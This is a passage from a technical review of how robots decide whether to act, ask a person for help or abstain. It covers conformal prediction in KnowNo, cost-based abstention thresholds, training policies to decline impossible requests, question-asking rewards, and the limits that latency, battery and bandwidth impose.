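How likely a warning is to be correct also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures and interrupts 20% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 75% of its alarms are correct. If only a tenth fail, 25% are correct, and the rest stop runs that would have succeeded. *SAFE*'s real-robot data had 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, so a detector that looks useful on such data could raise mostly false alarms on a more reliable robot.

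### Conformal prediction, step by step

None of these signals can be trusted as a probability without adjustment. Conformal prediction can still use them to build a dependable set of options, because its guarantee holds even if the signals are badly calibrated.

Suppose a household robot has nine past orders for which someone has recorded the right action. The planner's confidence in the right action for each order was 95%, 91%, 88%, 80%, 74%, 66%, 52%, 31% and 12%. The owner wants the set to contain the right action 80% of the time.

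1. Subtract each confidence from 1. The results, called nonconformity scores, are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.48, 0.69 and 0.88. A high score means that the planner gave the right action little confidence.
2. Work out which score to use as the cut-off. With n past cases and a permitted error rate of ε, it is number (n + 1)(1 − ε) in ascending order, rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8, or the eighth score, which is 0.69.
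3. For each new order, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.69, or 31%.

If the planner gives 90% to putting the milk in the fridge, only that option stays in the set. If it gives 48% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both stay.

The method works because, if the new order comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The new score therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the set includes the right action.

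A stricter target makes the sets larger. At 90% the cut-off is the ninth score, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of 12% or more. At 95% the cut-off would be the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option. A 95% target needs at least 19 past cases.

Nine cases are also too few because the 80% is an average over all the sets of nine that the owner might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a worse cut-off. There is about a 7% chance that the true rate is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and chose a stricter cut-off so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. To promise 85% this way, a designer has to aim for about 89%.

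### KnowNo: ask if more than one option remains

Ren and colleagues built these steps into a system called KnowNo, which much later work followed. A language model reads a description of the scene and the order, then writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and prompts the model to choose one by letter, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. Conformal prediction then removes the options below the cut-off. If one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the task.

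For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past task by the planner's lowest confidence in a correct step. Its guarantee then applies to the whole plan, which is useful because high confidence in each step doesn't ensure high confidence in the plan. Labelling 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

In the robot tests, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a planner that never asked for help and with a simpler rule that adds options, most confident first, until their combined confidence passes a threshold. They tuned the simpler rule to get as many plans right as KnowNo did. In one test, an arm sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled orders like the one about the bowl and the microwave.

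| Test | Method | Asked for help | Correct plans | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 58% of steps | 76% | 74% |
| | Simpler rule | 72% of steps | 76% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 0% | 41% | 38% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 67% of tasks | 87% | 76% |
| | Simpler rule | 81% of tasks | 87% | 75% |
| | Never asks | 0% | 62% | 51% |

KnowNo asked less often than the simpler rule, but still asked often. In the kitchen, it asked 67 questions per 100 tasks and completed 25 more tasks than it would have without asking. That is an improvement only if a question is less than about 0.37 times as bad as a failed task. In the sorting test, it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

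A worse planner meets the same target by asking more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last letters on the list, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the rate of asking rose to 86%.

KnowNo may also have succeeded partly because its orders were simple. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen instructions that differ in one detail, such as "a ceramic mug" and "a mug" in a kitchen with several mugs. With language models that are now old, KnowNo and its rivals usually asked for help either almost every time or almost never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. The planners often assigned nearly all their confidence to one option, which gives conformal prediction little information for deciding when to ask.

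### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over cases like those in the calibration set, not to each particular scene. If a third of a robot's orders come at dusk and the rest in daylight, it could be right 95% of the time in daylight and 50% at dusk, and still meet a target of 80%. The target would not hold for someone who uses the robot only at dusk.

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the plan. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed 76%, because the arm sometimes failed to carry it out. Ren and colleagues also assume that the written description of the scene is accurate and that the person answers correctly.

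The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes, because the new case doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect on failure detectors by comparing two common conformal methods, which limit only the rate of false alarms, with a stricter one that limits false alarms and missed failures together. On familiar tasks, the stricter method met both limits every time it returned a threshold, while the common ones met theirs in 57% to 71% of experiments. On new tasks, the stricter method met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of experiments, depending on the limit, while the common ones met it in at most 21%.

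The stricter method can also show, before anyone switches the robot on, that no threshold meets both limits. This was the result in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments.

The calculation leaves out how bad it is to ask. The user chooses an error rate, and the robot asks as often as that rate requires. In the example with nine cases, suppose the planner gives one option 33% and four others less than 20% each. Only one option clears the cut-off of 31%, so the robot acts, although it is probably wrong. Under Chow's rule, if a question is 0.3 times as bad as a mistake, the robot would need a confidence of 70% to act. The method can also make a robot ask needlessly. A drone that gave 50% to each of two back doors on the same step would stop to ask which one to use.

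### Asking fewer and better questions

A shortlist can contain the right answer and still produce a bad question. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) describes a robot that is told to bring a soda and asks whether the person wants Coke, Sprite or an apple. This counts as a success by KnowNo's measures, even though an apple is not a soda. The paper therefore also measures how often the robot is unsure when the order is clear, which corresponds to over-abstention, and how often it is wrong when it is sure, which corresponds to under-abstention.

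Liang and colleagues address this by improving the planner's reasoning before the conformal step. A language model first studies 400 tasks with known correct options and explains why those options are right. For each new order, the system finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The planner then reasons about the order before giving its confidences. The cut-off comes from a separate set of 400 cases. They report better success and safety than earlier planners, with fewer unnecessary questions for the same guarantee.

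*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the planner itself. Training penalizes the planner when its set of candidate actions contains the right action and at least one other. The method periodically recomputes the cut-off for including an action as the planner changes. On robot planning problems, this produced smaller sets and fewer requests for help than ordinary fine-tuning.

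### Choosing between a question and a correction

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The system built by Yuan and colleagues does not assume this. Its shortlist contains the predicted outcomes of the robot's own candidate motions, and it requests a correction if only "none of the above" is left on the list.

The hard part is getting a vision-language model to give "none of the above" enough weight. Suppose a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate motions lead to the right-hand hole. A model asked directly tends to choose the right-hand hole because that is the only outcome available. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the person might mean, give each meaning a probability, and judge the outcomes under each one separately. The chance that the person is left-handed then counts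 towards "none of the above". Prompting the model to reason step by step worked badly, and in some versions the robot asked a question almost every time.

Calibration used 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, with a target of 85%, and the tests used 20 clear and 20 ambiguous orders for each task. When a real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, the base policy succeeded 35% of the time on both kinds of order. Letting an uncalibrated model choose among the motions raised this to 80% on clear orders but only 50% on ambiguous ones. Calibrating the model and letting it ask questions raised the figures to 85% and 65%, and learning from people's corrections raised them to 90% and 80%. With 20 trials per figure, a single trial changes the result by five percentage points, so the smaller differences could be luck.

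The final average for the cup task was 85%, exactly the target. For a harder task, fitting a table leg into a hole, it was about 73%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower result to the part of the system that predicts outcomes, which is less reliable when objects must make precise contact. The guarantee depends on those predictions being right.

In the cup task, people had to step in for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. This count treats each question as one step of human effort, which favors a system that asks questions. That system's advantage shrinks if answering a question takes as long as guiding the arm for several seconds.

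### Acting, thinking or abstaining

A robot can also use uncertainty to decide how much computing to do. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) adds a small router to a VLA. Before the robot moves, the router measures how unfamiliar the first image and the instruction are. The robot acts if the situation is familiar and abstains immediately if it is very unfamiliar. If the situation is partly familiar, a vision-language model describes the scene and suggests sub-goals, and the system adds this text to the instruction and measures again. The robot then acts if the result looks familiar and abstains otherwise.

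The router learns to treat situations in which the VLA succeeded as familiar and those in which it failed as unfamiliar. Izzo and colleagues had few real examples in between, so they created some by blending familiar and unfamiliar ones. Most of the router's performance came from the image. On the three-way choice, it scored 84 out of 100 with images alone, 55 with instructions alone, and 86 with both, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

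In simulation, the router delayed the first movement by 0.5 seconds when the robot acted directly and by 1.6 seconds when it thought first, but abstaining saved far more time. Izzo and colleagues moved objects or changed the task so much that a small VLA nearly always failed. Without the router, these runs usually lasted more than 150 seconds. With the router, the robot abstained in 236 of 240 runs and used 96% less time. Across both VLAs tested, 641 of 682 abstentions prevented a failure, and the other 41 were unnecessary.

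The gains in success were smaller. Over 720 runs with each VLA, routing added 23 successes for the smaller model and 48 for the larger. The pattern was the same on a real arm, with 30 runs in each row.

| Situation | Success without router | Success with router | Average time without | Average time with | Abstentions | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 97% | 115 s | 109 s | 0 | 0 |
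| Familiar task, new distracting objects | 37% | 50% | 190 s | 78 s | 15 | 4 |
| New objects or ambiguous orders | 7% | 13% | 207 s | 25 s | 25 | 2 |

Thinking took little time for what it achieved. In the least familiar situations, the robot thought 14 times, went on to act in five of those runs and succeeded in four. Each pause lasted 1.6 seconds, for a total of about 22 seconds. A robot arm at a table can wait that long, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 16 metres during a single pause.

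The value of abstaining depends on how bad it is to leave a task undone. In the runs with new distracting objects, 11 of the 15 abstentions avoided a failure. By Chow's rule, abstaining in those 15 runs was better than acting if an undone task is less than 0.73 times as bad as a failed one. This condition is easy to accept if failure means a broken glass, but harder to accept if it means only a missed grasp that the robot could retry.

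The router runs once, before the robot moves, so it can't respond if someone reaches into the workspace halfway through. It also treats an ambiguous order as a kind of unfamiliarity, so the robot thinks or gives up even though a short question to the person might have resolved the ambiguity.

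## How is a robot trained to decline at the right rate?

A robot can estimate its uncertainty well and still decline too often or too rarely. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that developers usually train a VLA by pairing every input with a demonstrated action, and that some also delete the moments when the robot stood still. The training data therefore contains no examples of holding back. When Jang and colleagues gave six VLAs an empty instruction in simulation, the robot started moving in every episode. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of them.

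Designers have four main ways to teach a robot when to decline. They can fit a threshold after training, fine-tune the model on requests it should decline, train a selector together with the model, or use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

### Fitting a threshold after training

The cheapest method leaves the model as it is. The designer collects cases from outside the training data, records the model's confidence and whether it was right, and picks the threshold τ with the lowest average loss:

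L(τ) = (mistakes at or above τ + c × cases below τ) / n

Here c is the penalty for declining, as in Chow's rule, and n is the number of cases. If c changes, the designer only has to repeat this sum, but this also makes it easy for an operator to make the robot less cautious after release.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Jang and colleagues built a gate that compares the motion a VLA plans for the given instruction with the motion it plans for an empty one. If the difference is below a threshold, the instruction has had little effect and the gate holds the arm still. They set each model's threshold so that random variation alone would exceed it only 5% of the time. With five of the six models, the gate stopped at least 96% of the episodes that had no real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of ordinary instructions. With the sixth, it blocked 22% of ordinary instructions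 and let through 34% of episodes in which the instruction was "xxx".

### Fine-tuning on requests the robot should decline

Fine-tuning changes the model by training it on examples of declining. Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction in about 15% of training samples with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct response. They trained three models this way, changing only the random seed. In 1,800 test episodes without a real task in the instruction, the three models never completed a task, while a model trained without the replacements did so in 60.5% to 63% of episodes. Success on ordinary instructions stayed about the same.

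Keeping the arm still was harder. With one seed, the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting point in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, depending on the input. With another seed, the range was only 1% to 57%, because small motions added up over 300 steps. All three models also moved every time a request named an object that wasn't there, because they had learned to recognize non-instructions but not to judge whether a task was possible.

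In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a system directly on impossible requests. The system, Instruct-Verify-Act, checks whether a request fits the scene, then either carries it out or explains the problem and suggests an alternative. According to the project page, *IVA*, the training data covered nine simulated tasks with 800 episodes each. The team paired valid requests with impossible ones, which named either a plausible object that was absent or an absurd one, as in "open the top elephant". About 85% of the episodes contained an impossible request, but only at a tenth of their steps.

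In 225 test episodes, the system detected 100% of the plausible false requests and 97.8% of the absurd ones. It completed 42.7% of the feasible tasks, compared with 38.7% for a baseline without this training, a difference well within the margin of error. Learning to reject requests therefore did not measurably harm ordinary performance, although the robot still failed at more than half of what it accepted. Responding well to a false request was harder than detecting it. Hsieh and colleagues report gains over the baselines of 58.9% in detection and 27.9% in successful responses.

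Training examples need to cover more than missing objects. The taxonomy from Yeke and colleagues also includes contradictory instructions, tasks beyond the robot's capabilities, and requests for something already true, such as an order to close a drawer that is shut.

The threshold for declining depends on the proportion of impossible requests too. Suppose a designer trains a robot on equal numbers of possible and impossible requests, but only 5% of its owner's requests are impossible. If the model gives a request a 50% chance of being impossible, the request provides no evidence either way, so the true chance is the owner's 5%. A robot that declines at 50% would then refuse requests that are 95% likely to be possible. To decline only when a request is more likely impossible than not, the robot would have to wait until the model's estimate exceeds 95%. This correction assumes that each kind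 of request looks the same in the owner's home as it did in training.

Some examples also leave out the reason for declining. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied robots that search simulated buildings for an object. They paired each of 2,362 training instructions with a version that named an object absent from the room, and let the robot answer "not found". Training a robot to copy reference searches can make it give up too early, because many routes through a room are reasonable and nothing in a route marks when the search is complete.

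The paper's own system uses a trained navigator to reach the room, then a language model to direct the search. It may answer "not found" only after meeting a condition such as running out of unexplored places or using up its search budget. It reached the right room and gave the right verdict in 37.6% of episodes, compared with 33.8% for a standard navigation model with "not found" added as an answer. When it wrongly reported an object missing, 56% of the errors came from never reaching the room. In those cases, it would have been more useful to tell the owner that the robot couldn't get there.

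### Training a selector with a price or a target

Examples show which requests to decline, but they don't say how bad a needless refusal is. A selector can learn this from a price. It produces a number g between 0 (decline) and 1 (act) for each case, and training minimizes the average of

g × ℓ + (1 − g) × c

where ℓ is the loss from acting. Raising g slightly changes the total in proportion to ℓ − c. Training therefore pushes g up where the expected loss from acting is below c and down where it is above, which reproduces Chow's rule.

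If both parts are trained together from the start, the robot can get stuck declining everything before it has learned the task. An untrained robot choosing among ten bins is wrong about 90% of the time, so if c is 0.3, declining looks better in every case and g falls towards 0. But g also multiplies the loss that teaches the robot to choose a bin, so at g = 0.01 that loss has 1% of its normal strength. Designers can prevent this by teaching the task first, or by adding a second loss that counts every case in full.

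The alternative is to train with a coverage target, minimizing selective risk while requiring the average g to reach, say, 0.8. The target prevents the selector from declining every case during training, but it doesn't guarantee the same rate in use. A selector that acts on 80% of its training cases may act on far fewer in fog.

### How the price leads to always asking or never asking

A short calculation shows how a badly chosen penalty distorts a robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot receives 100 orders to fetch a cup. The house has one cup in 70 of these cases, two in 20 and four in 10. Without asking which cup is meant, the robot brings the right one 98% of the time when there is one cup, 50% when there are two and 25% when there are four. If it asks first, it succeeds 99% of the time in every case.

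If success earns a reward of 1 and each question carries a penalty of c, the average reward for asking is 0.99 − c. The robot should ask when c is less than the amount by which asking raises its chance of success, which is 0.01 with one cup, 0.49 with two and 0.74 with four. The last column of the table assumes that each question is really 0.2 times as bad as a failed order.

| Price in training | When the robot asks | Questions | Successes | Successes minus true cost of questions |
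|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Always | 100 | 99.0 | 79.0 |
| 0.2 | Two or four cups | 30 | 98.3 | **92.3** |
| 0.6 | Four cups | 10 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| 0.8 | Never | 0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

The robot that always asks has the highest success rate but the worst overall result, so a designer who compared only success rates would choose the wrong robot. The penalty for asking doesn't have to be exact, because any value between 0.01 and 0.49 produces the same behaviour here.

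### Rewarding useful questions

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a robot of this kind in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. In a simulated home, the robot had to fetch a particular object after a vague order such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". It could choose among 116 ready-made skills or ask a yes-or-no question about an object's appearance, size or location. Its reward at each step was

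r = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

Each of the first four terms applies only when its event happens. A language model, given full information about the scene, identified in advance which subgoals and questions would help. If a task needed K questions, each of the first K useful ones earned 1/K. The budget was normally K, so the robot was penalized for asking only when it asked more than K questions.

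The table compares this reward with several alternatives. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed. The new tasks generally needed more questions than the training tasks.

| Method | Success, new homes | Question ratio | Success, new tasks | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| Reward for subgoals, not questions | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
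| Reward for success only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Full reward, questions disabled | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on example runs | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Picking a matching object at random | 37.3% | – | 23.7% | – |

The robot trained only on success never asked anything, although questions carried no penalty beyond the 0.01 for each step. This is probably because it had to complete a long series of steps before it received any reward, and never did so often enough to learn. The robot rewarded for subgoals asked almost four times as many questions as it needed but did no better than picking at random, because it could not learn from the reward which questions were useful.

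Even the best robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in new homes, which may be partly because the penalty for asking was small. Each question over budget lowers the robot's score by 0.06 directly, and by up to 0.1 more because it delays the final reward by a step and training discounts later rewards by 1% per step. Counting only the reward of 10 for success, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points, a gain too small for most owners to accept an interruption.

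Ramrakhya and colleagues also report a score that divides success by one plus the number of missing or surplus questions. On new tasks, the robot trained by reinforcement learning scored 32.4 and the fine-tuned one 26.1, a much smaller gap than in success alone. When the researchers raised the question budget to as many as four above the minimum, both success and the number of questions rose.

A language model can also ask too few questions because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a ten-token question with 90% on each token has a probability of 35%, while a three-token command with 80% on each has 51%. Ramrakhya and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which removed the penalty for length and made training more stable.

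The results come from a simulation in which the robot's skills always worked and another language model played the owner. To reward the right questions, the method also needs complete information about each training scene, which would be hard to get in real homes.

### Estimating progress with and without a human

Asking for help is worthwhile only if the person's help improves on what the robot would have done alone. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a robot that explores tunnels and rough ground. When the robot gets stuck, a remote operator can send it a waypoint to drive to. One part of the robot's neural network predicts how much progress it will make alone, a second predicts how much it will make after the operator intervenes, and a third decides whether to ask.

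The team trained the network on records of 134 simulated missions. The robot earned 1 point for each step in which it explored new ground and lost 1 otherwise. It earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on the area gained, for a request that led to help and then progress, and lost 1 for a request that led to help without progress. When nobody responded to a request, the robot earned 1 point if it stayed stuck and lost 1 if it recovered alone.

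This reward penalises useless requests for help but not the use of the operator's time. Over a single step, a request with a one-in-three chance of bringing useful help earns, on average, at least as much as progress the robot is certain to make alone. This could easily teach the robot to ask constantly. That did not happen in the tests, perhaps because the training method discourages behaviour that is rare in the recorded missions.

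In simulation, the learned policy explored more ground than a fixed rule, a simpler learning method and a policy that applied two thresholds to the network's predictions. With simulated novice operators, reinforcement learning covered 217 square metres when it used both predictions and 199 without them, while the two-threshold policy covered 205.

The researchers then had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot outdoors and check labels on objects it had detected, in three ten-minute sessions. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

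| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People reported the highest workload when the robot never asked for help, because they had to keep watching it. A designer who sets a penalty for each question should therefore reduce it to account for the attention people save when they can rely on the robot to ask. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators may benefit less.

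The value of help is difficult to measure because a robot can't both receive help and go without it in the same situation. The helpfulness labels were based on progress after an intervention, which includes any progress the robot would have made anyway. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, which can't be done with a real mission. Help added 7.7 square metres on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.0.

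### Why one price cannot serve a whole mission

The right penalty for asking a question can change from minute to minute. Suppose it is 0.1 while the cup-fetching robot's owner is in the room and 0.6 while she is on the phone. With two cups in the house, asking is worth 0.49, so the robot should ask when she is in the room but not when she is on the phone. A fixed penalty would have to be above 0.49 to keep the robot from interrupting her call. But for an order where asking is worth only 0.2, the robot should still ask while she is in the room, which requires a penalty below 0.2, so no fixed penalty works for both orders.

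The delivery drone has the same problem, since a second look costs 2 on a full battery and 12 on a low one. A designer can vary this cost during training and give the policy its current value as an input, along with the battery level and the state of the radio link. The policy then learns a different threshold for each situation. Keeping the probabilities separate from the costs, as Derner does, also lets the threshold change with the situation, without retraining. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a separate policy for each question budget, which would be impractical for a cost that changes continuously.

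Whether a robot should ask a question now also depends on what it may need to ask later. If the robot may ask only one more question today, using it on two cups gains 0.49. Saving it for an order with an 80% chance of involving four cups and a 20% chance of involving one gains 0.59 on average. The robot should wait, even though asking now would help. Reinforcement learning can discover such trade-offs because it adds up rewards over time, provided that the policy can observe how many questions remain.

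Theory offers limited help when the penalty for abstaining changes. Neu and Zhivotovskiy extend their guarantee to a penalty that changes every round, and show that the guarantee is weakened only by rounds in which abstaining is penalized nearly as much as guessing at random would be on average. However, their program bases how often it abstains on how much its experts disagree, and ignores the current penalty. The guarantee also compares the program with the best single expert, which never abstains, so it doesn't show that the program abstains at the right moments.

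### Learning from partial feedback

A robot needs feedback on its mistakes to learn how often to decline, and its actions affect what feedback it gets. It usually gets the right answer when it asks a person, but if it acts without asking, it may never be told that it brought the wrong cup.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that learns the correct answer only when it asks for it. For example, a small device can classify something itself or send it to a better model over the internet, which takes time and battery power. The device has N candidate rules, each of which either answers or abstains on each of T cases. The aim is to make few mistakes without abstaining much more often than the error-free rule that abstains least.

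The device starts by trusting every rule and follows these steps for each case:

1. If all the remaining rules agree, do what they say.
2. If they disagree, abstain with a small probability p, learn the truth, and discard every rule that gave a wrong answer.
3. Otherwise, give any answer that a remaining rule suggests.

A bad rule survives until one of these random checks coincides with one of its mistakes. If the device checks 1% of the time, that takes about 100 mistakes on average. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

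mistakes ≤ 9N ln(2N/δ) / p

extra abstentions ≤ pT + √(2p(1 − p)T ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)

Checking more often reduces the first bound and raises the second. Setting p to √(N/T) makes both grow roughly with the square root of T, so the mistake rate falls over time. This trade-off is provably unavoidable, because in general the product of the two bounds must grow at least in proportion to T. Halving the bound on mistakes therefore roughly doubles the bound on extra abstentions.

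These bounds describe how extra abstentions and mistakes grow, and are too loose to certify a robot. For ten rules, a million cases and δ = 5%, they allow about 3,300 extra abstentions and 170,000 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues used a variant of the method in their experiments, which covered images and gas-sensor readings with 600 candidate rules. The variant favours rules that have seldom abstained, and discards a rule only when its observed mistakes exceed a small allowance. It abstained about as often as the rule with the fewest mistakes, or less. The researchers expect that choosing which cases to check would work better than checking at random. They leave open what happens when the cost of abstaining varies.

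The drone has the reverse problem, because it learns about the pad only by landing. Yu and Blanchard (2026) include this kind of feedback in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. An adversary mixes any number of strange cases into a stream of normal ones, and the learner may abstain on the strange ones for free. They prove that the rates of mistakes and needless abstentions can still both fall towards zero. But even a learner that always sees the truth can face a stream of a million cases on which it must expect at least about 31 mistakes or at least 500 needless abstentions.

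A drone that lands only above 92% confidence collects no evidence about landings at 85%, so the operator can't tell from its records whether the threshold is too cautious. Landing at random to find out would endanger people. The operator can instead check a random sample of the cases the drone declined, for example by asking customers what was on the pad. If 40 of 50 customers report a coat or another harmless object, about 80% of the refusals were needless, give or take 11 percentage points. This check takes a few messages and puts nobody at risk, but it depends on customers remembering and answering honestly.

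### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Trial and error works badly when a single mistake can permanently disable the robot. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each finished task, has 50 tasks left, and may drive into a hole it can't be rescued from. If asking a question reduces its reward by 0.2 and removes the risk, asking gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of falling in is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. With only two tasks left, that threshold rises to 10%.

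Reinforcement learning may miss this for two reasons. First, with the 1% discount per step that Ramrakhya and colleagues used, a reward 300 steps away is weighted at only 5% of its value, so losing the rest of a shift counts as a small loss. Second, the robot needs examples of falls to learn from. If it falls in on 0.4% of attempts, 1,000 training runs contain about four falls, and on real hardware each fall may mean losing a robot.

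Asking for help can keep the robot out of the hole if it recognizes the danger and asks while it can still stop. An operator who can only send waypoints can't get it out once it falls in. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar, Sharma and Finn had a learning system request help in states that might be irreversible.

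## What options remain when time, power or the radio link runs short?

A machine senses, reasons and asks for help while it is moving, draining its battery and sharing a limited radio link. If time, power or bandwidth runs short, it can lose an option that looked best a few seconds earlier.

### How far a machine travels while it decides

A robot moving at speed v covers v × t metres during a delay of t seconds. If it then brakes at a metres per second squared, it needs another v²/2a metres to stop. It can safely wait for an answer while moving only if both distances fit into the clear space ahead:

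v × t + v²/2a ≤ clear distance

The delay depends on the model and on where it runs. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites 458 milliseconds for a vision-language-action model on a robot's own computer, which is about 14 steps of a controller that updates 30 times a second. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model on a drone-class computer took about 2.8 seconds per answer. In *Beyond Link Quality* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a robot sent questions to a server that ten other clients were using, and the median reply took 10.1 seconds. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tried six models for emergency landings, and the slowest, GPT-5, averaged 25.8 seconds.

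The table applies these delays to a drone that can see 30 metres of clear air and brake at 4 metres per second squared. The delays come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Source of the delay | Delay | Distance covered at 10 m/s | Highest speed at which the drone can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model on board | 0.46 s | 5 m | 13.8 m/s |
| Small vision-language model on board | 2.8 s | 28 m | 8.0 m/s |
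| Vision-language model on a busy server | 10.1 s | 101 m | 2.9 m/s |
| GPT-5 in the cloud | 25.8 s | 258 m | 1.2 m/s |

At 10 metres per second, this drone needs 12.5 metres to brake, so it can wait at most 1.75 seconds before braking. At 5 metres per second, it can wait 5.4 seconds. Slowing down before asking is often the least disruptive way to keep the other options available.

Another option is to put a fast model on the robot and call the slow one only occasionally. The local model in VLA-ULAP takes 21 milliseconds to choose a short sequence of actions. On a real robot arm, it replaced about 70% of the calls to a large remote model with no observed drop in success rate. In two simulated tasks with changing scenes, it raised the success rate by 11 and 15.5 percentage points over a large model alone, partly because the robot reacted sooner.

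Cao and colleagues also tried several signals for choosing when to call the large model, but found none clearly and consistently better than calling it at regular intervals. A robot that can call the model regularly may therefore gain little from judging when a call is needed.

### Deciding within a fixed number of looks

A slow indoor robot can usually stop at any moment, but it can't look around forever. *SafeVantage* (Lewis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that is asked whether a house contains a certain kind of object, such as a paper towel. It gets 8 or 12 actions and a limit on travel, and then has to answer yes, answer no or abstain.

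For each possible answer, the system records which viewpoints supported it and where the object appeared to be from each one. The robot says yes only if the estimated probability is high enough and the object appears in roughly the same place from two different positions. It says no if the probability is low enough, and otherwise it abstains. The estimate accounts for how much of the house the robot has covered, since failing to see a towel from the doorway is weak evidence that there isn't one.

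Once the robot has a possible sighting, it predicts the chance of seeing the object from each reachable position. It uses these predictions to choose its next viewpoint by value of information, favouring short trips. The loss is 5 for a wrong yes, 2 for a wrong no, 0.5 for an abstention and 0.001 for each metre travelled. On these figures alone, the robot should say yes when the probability that yes is correct is above 90% and no when it is below 25%, although Lewis and colleagues tuned the actual thresholds on separate houses.

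The tests covered 232 simulated houses, with 7,424 episodes for each method and budget. In each comparison, the rival is the method that did best in validation.

| Actions allowed | Method | Cases answered | Average loss | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | SafeVantage | 58% | 0.384 | 4.9 m |
| 8 | Rival | 38% | 0.396 | 7.2 m |
| 12 | SafeVantage | 64% | 0.365 | 7.4 m |
| 12 | Rival | 52% | 0.369 | 8.4 m |

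A robot that always abstained without moving would have a loss of 0.5. In another 233 houses, SafeVantage again had a lower loss than the competing methods, by 0.024 with 8 actions and 0.015 with 12.

SafeVantage had the lower total loss because it answered more often. With 8 actions, after the losses for travel and abstention are subtracted, its mistakes produced an average loss of 0.29 per answer, compared with 0.21 for the rival, so its selective risk was worse. If both methods kept behaving as they did in the test, the rival would have the lower total loss whenever the loss for an abstention was below 0.44. New thresholds might change that result, but the ranking depends on the loss assigned to abstaining.

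The loss also leaves out the time each action takes. Four actions beyond the first 8 reduced the loss by 0.019, or about 0.005 per action, which is a hundredth of the penalty for abstaining. A robot should stop after 8 actions if the time for another is worth more than that reduction. The distance penalty hardly limits the search either, since 500 metres of travel add as much to the loss as one abstention. In practice, the main limit on the search is the fixed budget.

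### What waiting does to the battery

A hovering drone uses most of its energy to stay in the air. Azimi and colleagues measured the time and computing energy of three arrangements: running the model entirely on the drone, running it entirely on a remote server, and splitting it so that the drone processes the image and the server writes the answer. The table adds the energy a drone would use to hover during that time, assuming hovering takes 200 watts.

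| Where the model runs | Computing energy on the drone | Time, poor link | Hovering energy | Time, moderate link | Hovering energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
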